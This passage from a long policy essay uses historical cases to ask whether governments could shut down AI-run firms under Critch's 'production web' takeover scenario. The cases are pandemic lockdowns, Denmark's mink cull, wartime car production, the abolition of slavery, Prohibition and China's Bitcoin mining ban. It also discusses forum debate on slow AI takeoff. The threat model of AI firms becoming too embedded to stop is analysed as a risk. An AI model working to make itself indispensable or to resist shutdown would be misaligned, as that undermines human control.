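The first term is the business's usual number of visits. The second captures anything that affected the whole commuting zone that week, such as alarming news. "Order" is 1 if the county had a stay-at-home order and 0 if it didn't, and "deaths" is a measure of COVID-19 deaths in the county so far. When Goolsbee and Syverson left out the second term and deaths, β was −0.714, which would mean orders cut visits by half. With both included, β was −0.076, a cut of a little over 7%.

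Total visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the middle of April. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute 7 percentage points of that to the law and the rest to people's own choices. Their equation implies a smaller share for the law, because the 7% applies only to the customers who were still coming. If fear reduced two shops from 100 customers a day to 44 each, an order affecting one of them would cut its customers by 3 more, to 41.

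They checked the result in several ways. It was nearly the same whether the place across the border never had an order or just issued one at a different time. Orders reduced visits by about 8% when they began, and visits recovered by about 5% when they ended. Customers did not rush to the shops the week before an order. They also did not travel farther once it was in force, as they would have if people in Memphis, for example, had been driving to Arkansas for haircuts.

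Other patterns in the data suggest that people stayed away out of fear. Visits dropped before most orders were in place, and they dropped further in counties with more deaths. At the lowest point, the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry had lost over 70% of their visits, while the quietest fifth had lost only about 45%, which suggests that people who went out avoided crowds.

The orders greatly changed where people went. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits there by almost 30% and raised visits to food shops by 27%. When "non-essential" businesses closed, "essential" ones gained roughly as many customers as the closed ones lost.

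The comparison may understate the effect of the orders, though. An order in Illinois may have frightened people in Iowa by suggesting that the outbreak was serious. Customers would then have stayed away in both states, and Goolsbee and Syverson would have counted that as an effect of fear rather than of the order. The phone data also leave out factories and offices. Goolsbee and Syverson mention another team that attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, although they note that the fall may have begun before the policies did.

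A wider comparison gives the law more weight. Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020), at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used Google's location data for 128 countries and found that a full lockdown reduced people's movements by about 25% within a week, while a doubling of daily cases reduced them by about 2%. Since cases doubled many times, the law and voluntary caution had nearly comparable effects overall. Caution mattered more in rich countries, where people could work from home or live on savings and benefits, than in the poorest countries, where people could not afford to stay at home unless they had to.

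Both results can be right. Fear may explain most of the decline in shopping in America and much less of the decline in poorer countries. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* does not show that orders were pointless. Syverson told Chicago Booth that people take care until the trouble of doing so outweighs the danger to themselves, but that they don't fully count the danger to others. Government orders have to account for that danger.

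An order to shut down AI-run firms would have to cause nearly all of the drop in business, with little help from public fear. Shoppers in April 2020 stayed away from crowded stores because going in might kill them. Buying cheap goods from an AI-run company carries no such risk, and Critch expects these companies, unlike a pandemic, to look beneficial. The best evidence on what an order can do without much local danger comes from Caselli and colleagues, who studied 15 large economies that had locked down nationally because of severe outbreaks in a few regions. Movement also fell sharply in regions with few cases. So the law can do a lot by itself, although people in those regions had seen news of the outbreaks elsewhere.

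### Paying people to stop

Governments started paying out support almost as soon as they started closing businesses. In April 2020 the IMF counted $3.3 trillion in extra spending and tax relief worldwide, and another $4.5 trillion in loans, guarantees and investments in companies. The total had reached $9 trillion by 20 May, according to the IMF's *Tracking the $9 Trillion Global Fiscal Support to Fight COVID-19* (2020). Japan had planned cash payments for some households and in April extended them to everyone, at an additional cost of $83 billion. By the IMF's count, governments had announced $16.9 trillion in spending and tax measures alone by late 2021, nearly a fifth of the world's annual output.

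Much of the money went to preserving businesses and jobs while work stopped. European governments in particular paid employers to keep staff employed on shorter hours or none, and the ILO found that Europe and Central Asia lost the smallest share of jobs.

Most of the money was borrowed, and not every country could borrow. Governments, households and companies worldwide added $27 trillion to their debts in 2020. Rich countries and China accounted for more than 90% of the increase and all other countries for about 7%, according to the IMF's *Transcript of October 2021 Fiscal Monitor Press Briefing* (2021). Low-income countries imposed restrictions quickly in the spring of 2020 but lifted them sooner than richer countries, and most people there had to work to survive.

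Lenders were probably also more willing to finance a temporary shutdown than they would have been to finance a permanent one. A restaurant that reopens in the summer pays taxes again, and those taxes help repay the debt. A government that permanently closed its AI-run firms would have to borrow against whatever economy remained.

### How long people put up with it

Protesters blocked the streets around Michigan's capitol on 15 April 2020 to oppose the state's order, issued about three weeks earlier. Wisconsin's Supreme Court struck down that state's order on 13 May, and bars reopened the same evening. By mid-May several other states had repealed their orders or let them expire.

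Governments elsewhere replaced general closures with narrower ones, partly because, according to the ILO, people accepted measures more readily when they applied to particular places or industries and did less economic harm. In January 2021, fewer than 3% of the world's workers lived in countries that closed all but essential workplaces nationwide, while another 77% lived in countries with compulsory closures for particular areas or industries. In northern, southern and western Europe, however, nearly 40% of workers were back under the strictest rules, and people accepted this second shutdown after restrictions had eased over the summer.

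China continued its shutdowns the longest, well after most countries had ended theirs. It kept closing whole cities until protests broke out in several of them in late November 2022, and it dropped most of its rules on 7 December, a little under three years after it sealed off Wuhan. The pandemic shutdowns therefore offer no precedent for a government keeping AI-run firms closed indefinitely.

### Denmark's mink

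Denmark's mink industry closed in 2020 and never came back. Denmark had been the top exporter of mink to luxury fashion labels. It had about 1,100 mink farms and 15.5 million mink, according to *State Aid SA.61945 (2021/N)* (2021), the European Commission's decision approving compensation for the farmers.

In June 2020 inspectors found the coronavirus on a mink farm in North Jutland. The virus spreads and mutates quickly among caged mink, and by 2 November it had reached 191 farms. Danish scientists feared that one mutated form, cluster 5, might weaken the vaccines then in development. On 4 November the government announced that it would have every mink in the country killed. Two days later it wrote to all mink farmers, set a deadline of 19 November, and offered a "tempo bonus" to those who met it.

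The Danish government had no legal authority to order the killing of healthy mink. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen admitted this within a week and apologized (Courthouse News, *Denmark Sorry for Legal Bungle Behind Mink Virus Cull*). Buttler (2020), in *Denmark's mink-cull law is dead*, put the number already slaughtered by then at 10 million or more. Parliament did not authorize the cull until late December, and by early February there were no mink left.

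The agriculture minister, Mogens Jensen, resigned. He had told parliament that he found out about the missing authority at the weekend. The Copenhagen Post's *PM's conduct was "grossly misleading and clearly illegal"* reports that an official inquiry later concluded he had learned about it on 5 November, the day before the letters went out.

The scientific case has partly held up. Later investigations traced half of the human infections in North Jutland to mink farms. But on 19 November, the day of the deadline, the health ministry said that cluster 5 had probably already died out.

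Farmers could choose between two kinds of compensation. Those who wanted to start again had their fixed costs covered until the ban ended. Those who gave up handed their cages, sheds and machinery to the state, and received the value of the equipment plus ten years of expected profits. The government based the profit estimate on a price of 333 kroner per skin, the average for 2010 to 2019 without the best and worst years. Prices had fallen a long way by 2019. The accountants Ernst & Young thought 234 kroner more likely, and the difference cost the state about 10 billion kroner, according to a Danish investigation reported by The Local (2024). The government argued that fur prices rise and fall with fashion, so a single bad year was a poor guide.

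Almost all of Denmark's mink farmers gave up the business. Farmers' closure compensation averages about 12 million kroner (€1.6 million) per farm. With payments to related businesses, bonuses, administration and demolition, the total cost will be about 29 billion kroner (€3.9 billion), the food ministry told parliament (Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri, 2025). Killing the mink took about three months, but the last compensation cases should be finished in the third quarter of 2028, according to B.T.'s *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026).

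Denmark had only seven mink farms left in October 2026, when the government decided that they too would have to close, Ipsen (2026) reported in *Minkavl i Danmark forbydes*. An EU ban on mink farming takes effect in August 2027, farms have two more years to wind down, and Denmark will not ask for an exemption, according to The Copenhagen Star's *Denmark will not seek exemption from EU mink farming ban* (2026).

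The mink cull shows how quickly a government can end an industry when it is frightened and willing to pay. This industry was also easy to close, because mink coats are a luxury, the farms could not hide millions of animals, and low prices must have made an offer of ten years' average profits attractive. The suspension became permanent because the government had destroyed the breeding stock and bought the equipment, whereas restaurants still had their kitchens and could reopen in the summer of 2020.

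### Detroit in 1942

Governments can sometimes halt an industry without paying it to stand idle. In early 1942, a few weeks after the United States entered the Second World War, the federal government ordered carmakers to stop building cars for civilians. The carmakers had built more than three million of them the year before. The last ones left the factories in February, and production did not resume until the summer of 1945.

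This stop was longer and more complete than almost any in 2020, and it affected the country's largest manufacturing industry. But the factories didn't close, because the government paid them well to make tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. Many workers lost some weeks of wages while the companies changed their machinery, but afterwards there was more work than before. Drivers kept their old cars going on rationed tyres and fuel.

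American carmakers resisted giving up civilian production in 1941, when cars were selling well and the country was still at peace. Once the country was at war, voters accepted that as a reason to stop, and the government would buy everything the factories could make. Cinemas that closed in 2020 had no other use, so governments had to pay for them to stay empty.

### What the pandemic says about governments

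Writers on AI risk quickly drew opposite lessons from the shutdowns. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote a forum post on the pandemic's possible lessons for a slow AI takeoff, in which AI systems grow more capable over years and give people time to react. She thought the pandemic was a bad sign because governments had failed to prepare for it even though earlier epidemics had given them ample opportunity. They might also fail to learn from the mistakes of weaker AI systems before stronger ones arrived.

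One commenter was more hopeful. Most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus, but a slow AI takeoff would leave years for the important decisions. He argued that countries could agree not to build powerful AI if it proved impossible to make safe. But unlike the pandemic, he said, AI might never produce a specific crisis that pushed governments to decide quickly.

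Another commenter answered that governments had failed at simple things. American regulators held up testing, health agencies made misleading statements, and countries waited three weeks to lock down after basic arithmetic showed they had to. The hopeful commenter had excused some of the failures because the pandemic raised many new problems. Krakovna replied that anyone could have foreseen a shortage of masks and gowns. The hopeful commenter conceded that governments had failed at known problems too, but still thought the extra time would make AI different.

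That debate was mostly about whether institutions would keep dangerous AI from being deployed. The production web presents a later problem, because the companies are already running when people decide to stop them. For that problem, the slow start of 2020 matters less than what happened afterwards. Governments that had dithered in February accepted enormous losses in March, which counts heavily against the claim that no government would ever do so to shut businesses down. But rising death counts forced the decision, people complied in large part out of fear, and the food supply was never at stake. The shutdowns are therefore little evidence of whether a government would act without those conditions.

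A three-week delay in March 2020 led to many deaths, but late lockdowns still worked because infections fell once people stayed apart. A government that waited too long to close AI-run firms might no longer be able to feed people without them. In that case, the hopeful commenter's extra years would help only if governments used them early, and nothing in 2020 suggests that governments act before they can see the damage.

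### The seven questions

1. Was the harm shown? Yes, and faster than in any other case. Chinese officials reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, and California's order came 11 weeks later. The lag was 16 years for CFCs and 66 for leaded gasoline. In Denmark it was about 20 weeks from the first infected mink farm to the letter to all farmers.

2. Was there a replacement? Often there was a partial one. People cooked instead of eating out, and many office workers did their jobs from home. They mostly went without theatres and cruises, which they could do because the essential businesses stayed open.

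3. Did part of the industry gain? Food shops took customers from restaurants, and employment grew in information, communication and finance. These businesses had not lobbied for the shutdown. They did make it easier to bear.

4. Who could give and enforce the order? National, state and local authorities all could, under public health laws, until courts or legislatures stopped them. Closed shops are easy to spot. In Denmark the government gave an order it had no right to give, and most farmers obeyed it.

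5. Were the losers paid or outvoted? Rich countries paid them, on a scale far beyond the €2.4 billion that Germany paid its nuclear companies. Poorer countries mostly couldn't, and their workers carried more of the loss themselves.

6. Were producers abroad bound? No treaty obliged any country to close anything. Most countries closed at about the same time because the same virus reached them all, so few businesses lost customers to foreign competitors that stayed open. Pressure from abroad also had some effect. Denmark worried that other countries would restrict travel and trade because of its mink, and Britain banned visitors from Denmark three days after the cull was announced.

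7. Did the industry need people who could refuse to cooperate? It did, and their refusal was a large part of the halt. Customers stopped coming and many workers stayed at home, with or without an order. Companies that sell mainly to each other and employ almost nobody would not lose much business that way.

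## Buying out or defeating the owners: slavery

Plantation slavery is the hardest historical test of the claim that no government could bear the consequences of shutting down AI-run companies. Slavery was profitable and protected by law, and whole economies depended on it. A planter who lost his slaves lost most of what he owned, whereas DuPont could stop making CFCs and stay in business. Governments still ended slavery everywhere in the Americas between 1777 and 1888. Britain did it by paying slave owners, and the United States did it through the kind of civil war that the officials Critch describes are afraid to start.

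### Was slavery dying anyway?

Britain's abolition of slavery is a precedent for halting a profitable industry only if slavery was still profitable when Britain acted. Historians have argued about whether it was since 1944, when Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, published *Capitalism and Slavery*. Williams argued that Britain's sugar colonies had been in decline since the American Revolution, with exhausted soil, indebted owners and a dependence on a protected British market. In his account, industrialists who wanted free trade no longer had any use for them. He summarized his view as "Overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation," a line quoted in a 1988 essay in The New York Review of Books.

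The American historian Seymour Drescher attacked this account in *Econocide* (1977), using the trade statistics Williams had relied on. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), which sides with Drescher, reports that British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The colonies also had plenty of land left. Drescher's *The Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and the British Intercolonial Slave Trade* recalls the politician George Canning's warning to Parliament in 1802 that Trinidad, which Britain had just acquired, had almost as much unused sugar land as Jamaica, whose planters had imported nearly 700,000 Africans over a century.

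There is still evidence for Williams's argument. Many people at the time thought the planters were in trouble, and the historian David Beck Ryden found support for that view in the Jamaican archives. In *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003), he uses sugar prices and estimated slave prices to argue that a sugar glut caused a financial crisis just before the ban of 1807.

The two findings are compatible, since a growing industry can also produce too much. A glut may explain why the planters were weak in 1807, but it doesn't show that their industry was bound to decline. Later production figures favour Drescher. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210%. Petley (2012), in *Rethinking the fall of the planter class*, reports that scholars now tend to attribute the planters' fall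 mainly to the abolitionists and to new forms of slave resistance, though few think the rise of capitalism played no part.

British planters were weaker by 1833, largely because Parliament had banned the slave trade in 1807. In most of the sugar colonies, more slaves died than were born, so without new captives their numbers fell. According to Higman, the enslaved population of the British Caribbean dropped from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834. Banning the trade probably made it cheaper to abolish slavery itself.

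### Britain buys out its slave owners

The abolitionists began with the slave trade because they expected slavery to die out without it. In 1791–92 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. The House of Commons voted for a ban in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved it, and the French Revolution then made all reform look dangerous. Parliament stopped the trade to colonies captured from France in 1806 and banned the trade completely in 1807.

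Planters did not treat their slaves any better once they could no longer buy new ones, and in 1823 the abolitionists started to campaign for emancipation itself. In 1833 nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for it, almost twice as many as could vote. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act that August, and it took effect a year later.

The act gave the owners £20 million. Most abolitionists objected that nobody could own a person, so there was nothing to compensate. But men of property still dominated Parliament, and they did not want to set a precedent for taking property without payment. The sum was about 40% of a year's government spending, according to HM Treasury's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2018), and between 5% and 6% of a year's national income, based on Kaufmann and Pape's figures for the national debt. The government borrowed the money, and because the loan ended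 up in a bond with no fixed repayment date, the Treasury did not finish paying it off until 2015.

Commissioners divided the £20 million according to slave prices in each colony in the 1820s. For most field workers, owners received about £65 per person in British Guiana, where the soil was rich, and about £22 on the old sugar island of St Kitts. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) traces part of the money through the Bank of England's ledgers. Owners who received government stock quickly sold nearly all of it, often through London bankers and merchants who charged a commission.

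The more than 800,000 people whom the act freed received no compensation. Most of them had to keep working for the same masters without wages for up to six more years, under a system called apprenticeship, and this labour further compensated the owners. IBW21's *British Treasury's tweet shows slavery still misunderstood* puts the unpaid work at 45 hours a week. Many apprentices resisted, the masters were as harsh as before, and campaigners in Britain complained that the country had paid £20 million and still had slavery. Parliament ended apprenticeship in August 1838, two years early.

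The planters then discovered how much they had depended on force, because free people would not accept plantation discipline if they had any alternative. The planters turned to workers from Africa and India bound by contract for a term of years. In *Emancipation to Indenture*, Green counts more than half a million of these workers between 1834 and the First World War.

### Sixty years of policing the sea

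When Britain stopped trading in slaves, other countries took over the trade. From 1814 British diplomats negotiated treaties against it, and most governments agreed on paper to ban it. Few would let the Royal Navy search their ships, so slave traders could avoid searches by flying the flag of a country that refused, often the United States. Ships carried an average of about 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850.

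Britain responded with more force. It had fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty from 1844. In 1850 it fought a short, undeclared war against Brazil, sending warships into Brazilian harbours and burning slave ships there. Brazil stopped importing slaves that year, and Cuba followed in 1867. About 5,000 British people died in the campaign against the slave trade, mostly of disease.

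It is hard to say how many people this saved. The historian David Eltis, in work discussed by The New York Review of Books, estimates that about 2.25 million Africans reached the Americas between 1811 and 1860, and that another 290,000 would have been shipped without British pressure, a reduction of only about 11%. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with eliminating some 80% of the trade, but they are looking at how the trade finally ended, and both Brazil and Cuba gave it up under British coercion.

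Kaufmann and Pape also estimate what Britain lost by all this from 1808 to 1867, including the cost of freeing its own slaves:

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year (%) |
|---|---|
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24 |
| Less sugar to carry by sea | 0.23 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
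| Payment to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Total as printed | 1.78 |

The eight items add up to 1.95, and Kaufmann and Pape don't explain the difference or show how they calculated each item. Government spending on owners and patrols is a small part of the total. Nearly all the rest is business Britain would have done, or cheaper sugar it would have bought, if it had kept the slave trade and slavery. Estimates like these depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. If merchants who lost customers in Jamaica found new ones in India, the true loss was smaller.

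Even half the estimate would be a lot for a country to give up for the benefit of foreigners. Between 1975 and 1996, rich countries spent an average of 0.23% of their output on development aid that recipients did not have to spend on the donors' goods.

### Why British politicians accepted the cost

Kaufmann and Pape credit a committed minority that held the balance between two parties. Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who stood outside the Church of England, formed the core of the abolitionist movement. They believed God would punish England for slavery. They also saw the planters as allies of the aristocrats and bishops who kept Dissenters out of universities and public office, so attacking slavery was part of their fight against these opponents at home.

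In 1807 few Dissenters had any power, but the ruling class needed to show that it listened to the public. Banning the slave trade was one of the safest reforms because it hurt few people in England and did not change the political system. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class. The three largest Dissenting sects were about 6% of adults, but Dissenters made up about 21% of the new electorate. Between 140 and 200 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation won seats that year.

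For decades afterwards both parties needed these voters. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to let in cheaper sugar grown by slaves by removing the duties that protected British colonial sugar. Thirty-three of its own members deserted it, and the government fell. The duties lasted until 1846, and demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply once they were gone.

Kaufmann and Pape call such an alliance between politicians and moral activists a "saintly logroll", and admit that one case cannot show how often it would work. There is also evidence that members of Parliament acted from conviction. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes in Parliament on whether to end the naval patrols, which found that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols. This is compatible with the electoral explanation, since conviction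 can explain how individual members voted, and the Dissenters' position in elections can explain why governments kept bringing the policy forward.

### American owners would not sell

In 1860 there were 3,954,000 enslaved people in the United States, about six times as many as in the British Caribbean in 1834. At market prices they were worth around $3 billion to their owners, more than Americans had invested in railways and factories combined. The federal government spent about $63 million that year, so buying everyone's freedom would have taken almost 50 years of federal spending at full price, or almost 25 at half price. Britain's payment had equaled less than five months of British government spending.

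British slave owners also had less political power than American ones. Many British planters lived in England on the income from estates they seldom saw, and their colonies elected nobody to Parliament. By 1833 their firm supporters in the House of Commons numbered between 12 and 19. American slave owners lived among their slaves, ran the governments of 15 of the 33 states, and had supplied most of the presidents. Congress had no power to abolish slavery inside a state. That required a constitutional amendment approved by three-quarters of the states, and the slave states had more than enough votes to block it.

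Slavery ended peacefully in the parts of the United States where owners had less at stake. Fewer than 10% of the half million people enslaved in the thirteen colonies lived in the North, according to *Slavery in the United States*. Vermont abolished slavery in 1777, and most other northern states phased it out over decades. These states usually freed the children of enslaved mothers only after the children had worked for the owner for years. Beauvois, who has compared compensation across the Americas, counts this as another form of it, with owners receiving the children's labour instead of public money.

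Abraham Lincoln also hoped to end slavery by paying owners in the slave states that had stayed in the Union after the Civil War began. In late 1861 he drafted a plan for Delaware, which had only 1,798 enslaved people. The federal government would pay $400 for each person, $719,200 in total, and slavery would end gradually. Lincoln later pointed out that this was less than half a day's spending on the war. He calculated that, at the same price, freeing everyone enslaved in the four loyal slave states and the capital would cost less than 87 days of war spending.

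Lincoln's allies in Delaware never introduced the buyout bill because they found they lacked the votes in the state legislature. In July 1862 most of the congressmen from the loyal slave states turned down a general version of the offer. Money can't have been the main obstacle in Delaware, where slavery was nearly extinct and about nine in ten Black people were already free. Opponents there objected to federal interference and warned that emancipation would lead to racial equality. Compensating owners for lost property does nothing to satisfy people who want to keep a higher social status than others, including many who own no slaves.

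Congress could end slavery in Washington, D.C., without the owners' consent because it governed the city directly and most southern members had left by 1862. In April of that year it freed about 3,100 people there and set aside $1 million to pay owners who were loyal to the Union, at an average of no more than $300 for each person freed. The commissioners who handled the owners' claims brought in a slave dealer from Baltimore to help set the prices.

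Elsewhere in the South, the question of payment had come too late to prevent war. Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of new territories, and had said he would leave it alone where it existed. Seven states seceded before he took office. The owners went to war to prevent a limit on their industry's growth, before anyone had ordered it to close. Between 620,000 and 750,000 soldiers died. The direct costs to the two sides are estimated at more than $6 billion, about twice the market value of everyone in slavery.

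With hindsight, a buyout would have left both sides better off, but the owners expected to win, or at least to be left alone, and would not sell. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that American slavery could be ended only by war. That may be right for the United States in 1860, but ending slavery in a large slave economy did not always take a war. Brazil had 1,715,000 enslaved people in 1864 and abolished slavery in 1888 without a civil war or compensation. By then a law had freed newborn children, the number in slavery had fallen below 750,000, and so many people were walking off the coffee plantations that many owners had given up trying to hold them.

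### What enslaved people did

Plantations could not run without enslaved workers, who sometimes stopped the work themselves. In August 1791 they rose up in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, a French colony that produced more sugar than any other. Over the next 12 years they defeated French, Spanish and British troops, including an army that Napoleon sent to restore slavery. They declared independence in 1804, and theirs is the only slave revolt that ended slavery in a whole country.

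C. L. R. James, a Trinidadian historian, saw the Haitian rebels as labourers in revolt. Jacobin's *C. L. R. James, Eric Williams, and the End of Slavery* (2021) cites the anthropologist Sidney Mintz, who disagreed because the owners bought and sold the workers themselves, not just their work. Enslaved people could not resign or strike and go home as wage workers can, so to refuse they had to run away or fight, and either could mean death.

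Haiti's independence took the largest buyer of slaves in the Caribbean out of the trade, but planters in Cuba, the United States and elsewhere expanded to fill the gap. In 1825 France sent warships to Haiti and demanded 150 million francs, mainly to compensate the former owners. Haitians had ended slavery by winning a war, but they still spent decades paying this indemnity.

The revolt in Jamaica was defeated militarily, but it had more effect on the British government. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, organized a strike for wages to begin after Christmas 1831. It grew into a revolt of as many as 60,000 people. Militias led by planters killed hundreds, burned Baptist and Methodist churches, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. Attacking the churches and missionaries was a serious mistake in an election year, because Baptists and Methodists in England were about to get the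 vote. Thomas Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, warned of civil war in the colonies unless slavery ended. Parliament abolished slavery 20 months after the revolt began.

In the American South, white people outnumbered enslaved people by about two to one, and no revolt had come close to succeeding. The Civil War gave enslaved people a place to escape to. In May 1861, three men who had been building Confederate defences escaped to Fort Monroe in Virginia. The Union commander, Benjamin Butler, refused to return them, arguing that an army may keep property the enemy is using against it. Hundreds more arrived within weeks, and by the end of the war around half a million people had reached Union lines.

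Each enslaved person who escaped to Union lines was a worker lost to the Confederacy, and many then helped the Union. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, most of them former slaves. The Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 freed people only in areas still in rebellion, where Lincoln's officials could not enforce it, so in practice it took effect as people escaped or the army advanced. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country in December 1865, with no compensation for owners in Delaware, which had earlier turned down an offer of $400 per slave.

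### The seven questions

1. Was the harm shown? The cruelty was never much of a secret, and the argument was about whether it mattered more than property and trade. The American Quaker Anthony Benezet published *A Caution and Warning to Great Britain* in 1767. Counting from there, the lag was 40 years for the slave trade and 66 for slavery itself, the same as for leaded gasoline. Quakers in the American colonies had printed a tract against slavery in 1693, 172 years before the Thirteenth Amendment.

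2. Was there a replacement? Free workers could grow the same crops, but sugar cost more. Protecting British sugar from slave-grown competition cost consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846.

3. Did part of the industry gain? Sugar growers in India and Egypt did, though they had little influence on the decision. Once the British planters could no longer import slaves, they wanted the navy to stop their competitors from doing so.

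4. Who could give and enforce the order? Parliament could in Britain's colonies, and from 1812 it had the colonies register their slaves, which made smuggling harder. In the United States nobody could give the order until the slave states had left Congress, and it took an army to enforce it.

5. Were the losers paid or outvoted? British owners were both. Relative to the economy, they received far more than Germany's nuclear companies did. American owners outside Washington lost a war and received nothing, and in 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment made it unconstitutional to pay them.

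6. Were producers abroad bound? They were not in 1807, and Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. It took sixty years of treaties, bribes and gunboats to close the Atlantic slave trade.

7. Did the industry need people who could refuse to cooperate? More than any other industry here, and the owners knew it. They kept militias and patrols to make refusal as dangerous as possible. That worked until the enslaved had an army of their own, as in Haiti, or someone else's army within walking distance.

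## Attempts that failed: alcohol, Bitcoin mining and fossil fuels

The United States banned the trade in alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, and China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. Both governments had the authority to do so and quickly closed most of the legal businesses. But Americans went on drinking, and much of China's mining industry moved abroad or continued in secret. Governments have agreed for decades that fossil fuels cause serious harm, but none has ordered a general stop.

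### Alcohol: the customers stayed

Few orders to stop an industry have had a firmer legal basis than Prohibition. It took a constitutional amendment, which needed the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Temperance campaigners had worked towards it for about a century, and many states had already passed their own bans. The amendment took effect in January 1920 and outlawed making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Brewers and distillers received no compensation.

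Nobody knows exactly how much Americans drank during Prohibition, because bootleggers paid no taxes and kept no public records. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates it from deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, deaths from alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for psychosis caused by drink, and arrests for drunkenness. Miron and Zwiebel used records of alcohol sales from before and after Prohibition to estimate how each of these figures moved with drinking. They then used those relationships to estimate drinking in the 1920s. For example, if arrests had usually halved when drinking halved, a halving of arrests in 1921 would suggest that drinking had halved too.

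By this estimate, drinking at first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60% or 70% of it within several years. It hardly changed just after repeal and took about another decade to return to its earlier level.

All four indicators can mislead. Police may arrest more drunks even if the number of drunks hasn't risen. Deaths from alcoholism rise if the drink gets more poisonous, and bootleggers often sold industrial alcohol that manufacturers had poisoned on government orders. Cirrhosis deaths drop soon after people stop drinking, because the liver partly recovers, but they can take years or decades to rise after people start drinking more. They stayed low throughout the 1920s while the other indicators climbed. That may mean heavy drinkers did cut down, or that the damage had not yet killed them.

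The law may not have caused all of the early fall. Drinking was already declining before Prohibition began in 1920, and the federal government had restricted brewing and distilling during the First World War. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that these restrictions may have helped to reduce cirrhosis, and that state bans had made very little difference. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that national Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it.

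Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues the opposite, that Prohibition changed people's habits and kept consumption down long after 1933. The slow recovery in drinking after repeal fits that view, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that repeal came during the Great Depression, when many people had little money to spend on drink.

The ban did change what people drank. Whiskey was much easier to smuggle than beer, because a truckload of it contained roughly ten times as much alcohol. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites prices collected by Irving Fisher, an economist who supported Prohibition. In his figures, the price of beer rose by more than 700%, brandy by 433% and spirits by 270%. Miron is less sure that prices rose so much, because illegal sellers saved money by ignoring taxes and regulations, but alcohol remained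 plentiful either way.

The federal government began enforcing Prohibition with about 1,500 agents for a country of more than 100 million people. It needed state and city police to do most of the enforcement, and many of them were unwilling or bribed. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. A supporter of Prohibition could turn against the law while still disapproving of drink, if she had expected it to be easy to enforce and then read about gang murders and crooked policemen for ten years.

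The Depression then led to the repeal of Prohibition. Income tax receipts fell by more than half, and legal beer could provide both jobs and revenue. Before the income tax, taxes on alcohol had supplied about a third of federal revenue. Pierre du Pont, chairman of the chemical company that made Freon and leaded-gasoline additives, helped lead the campaign for repeal, partly in the hope that liquor taxes would replace income tax. Congress allowed weak beer in April 1933, and the states ratified repeal that December.

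The ban on alcohol failed partly because alcohol is easy to make. It needs only sugar, yeast and some simple equipment, so thousands of small producers could replace the breweries. Drivers wanted cheap fuel as much as drinkers wanted whiskey, but they could not make tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded gasoline, at home. Customers of AI-run firms would also still want cheap goods after a ban. Whether they could get them would depend on how small and how well hidden a working AI-run firm could be.

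### Bitcoin mining: the machines moved

In Bitcoin mining, specialized computers compete to guess a number. The winner adds the next batch of payments to the digital currency's shared record and collects new bitcoins. The guesses are random, so a miner's chance of winning equals its share of the total computing power, or hashrate.

Bitcoin mining is closer to a business run by machines than any other industry a government has tried to ban. A mine is a building full of computers and fans, with cheap electricity and an internet connection, and a few technicians can look after thousands of machines. It has no customers, because the Bitcoin software pays whichever miner adds the next block. But people still decide where to build and when to sell, so mining resembles an AI-run firm more in its labour than in its management.

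*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of the world's hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% by April 2021, before any national ban. Miners were used to moving. Each year many trucked their machines from Xinjiang, where they ran mostly on coal, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% in a single season.

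In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council, the national cabinet, demanded an end to Bitcoin mining. Provinces including Sichuan, Xinjiang, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia followed with their own measures, according to Baker McKenzie's *China's Central Bank Declares All Cryptocurrency Transactions Illegal* (2021). In a September notice, national authorities objected that mining used a lot of energy, emitted a lot of carbon and contributed little to the economy. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the notice banned new projects, barred power companies from supplying miners, and made the ban on new mines a factor in judging officials' performance.

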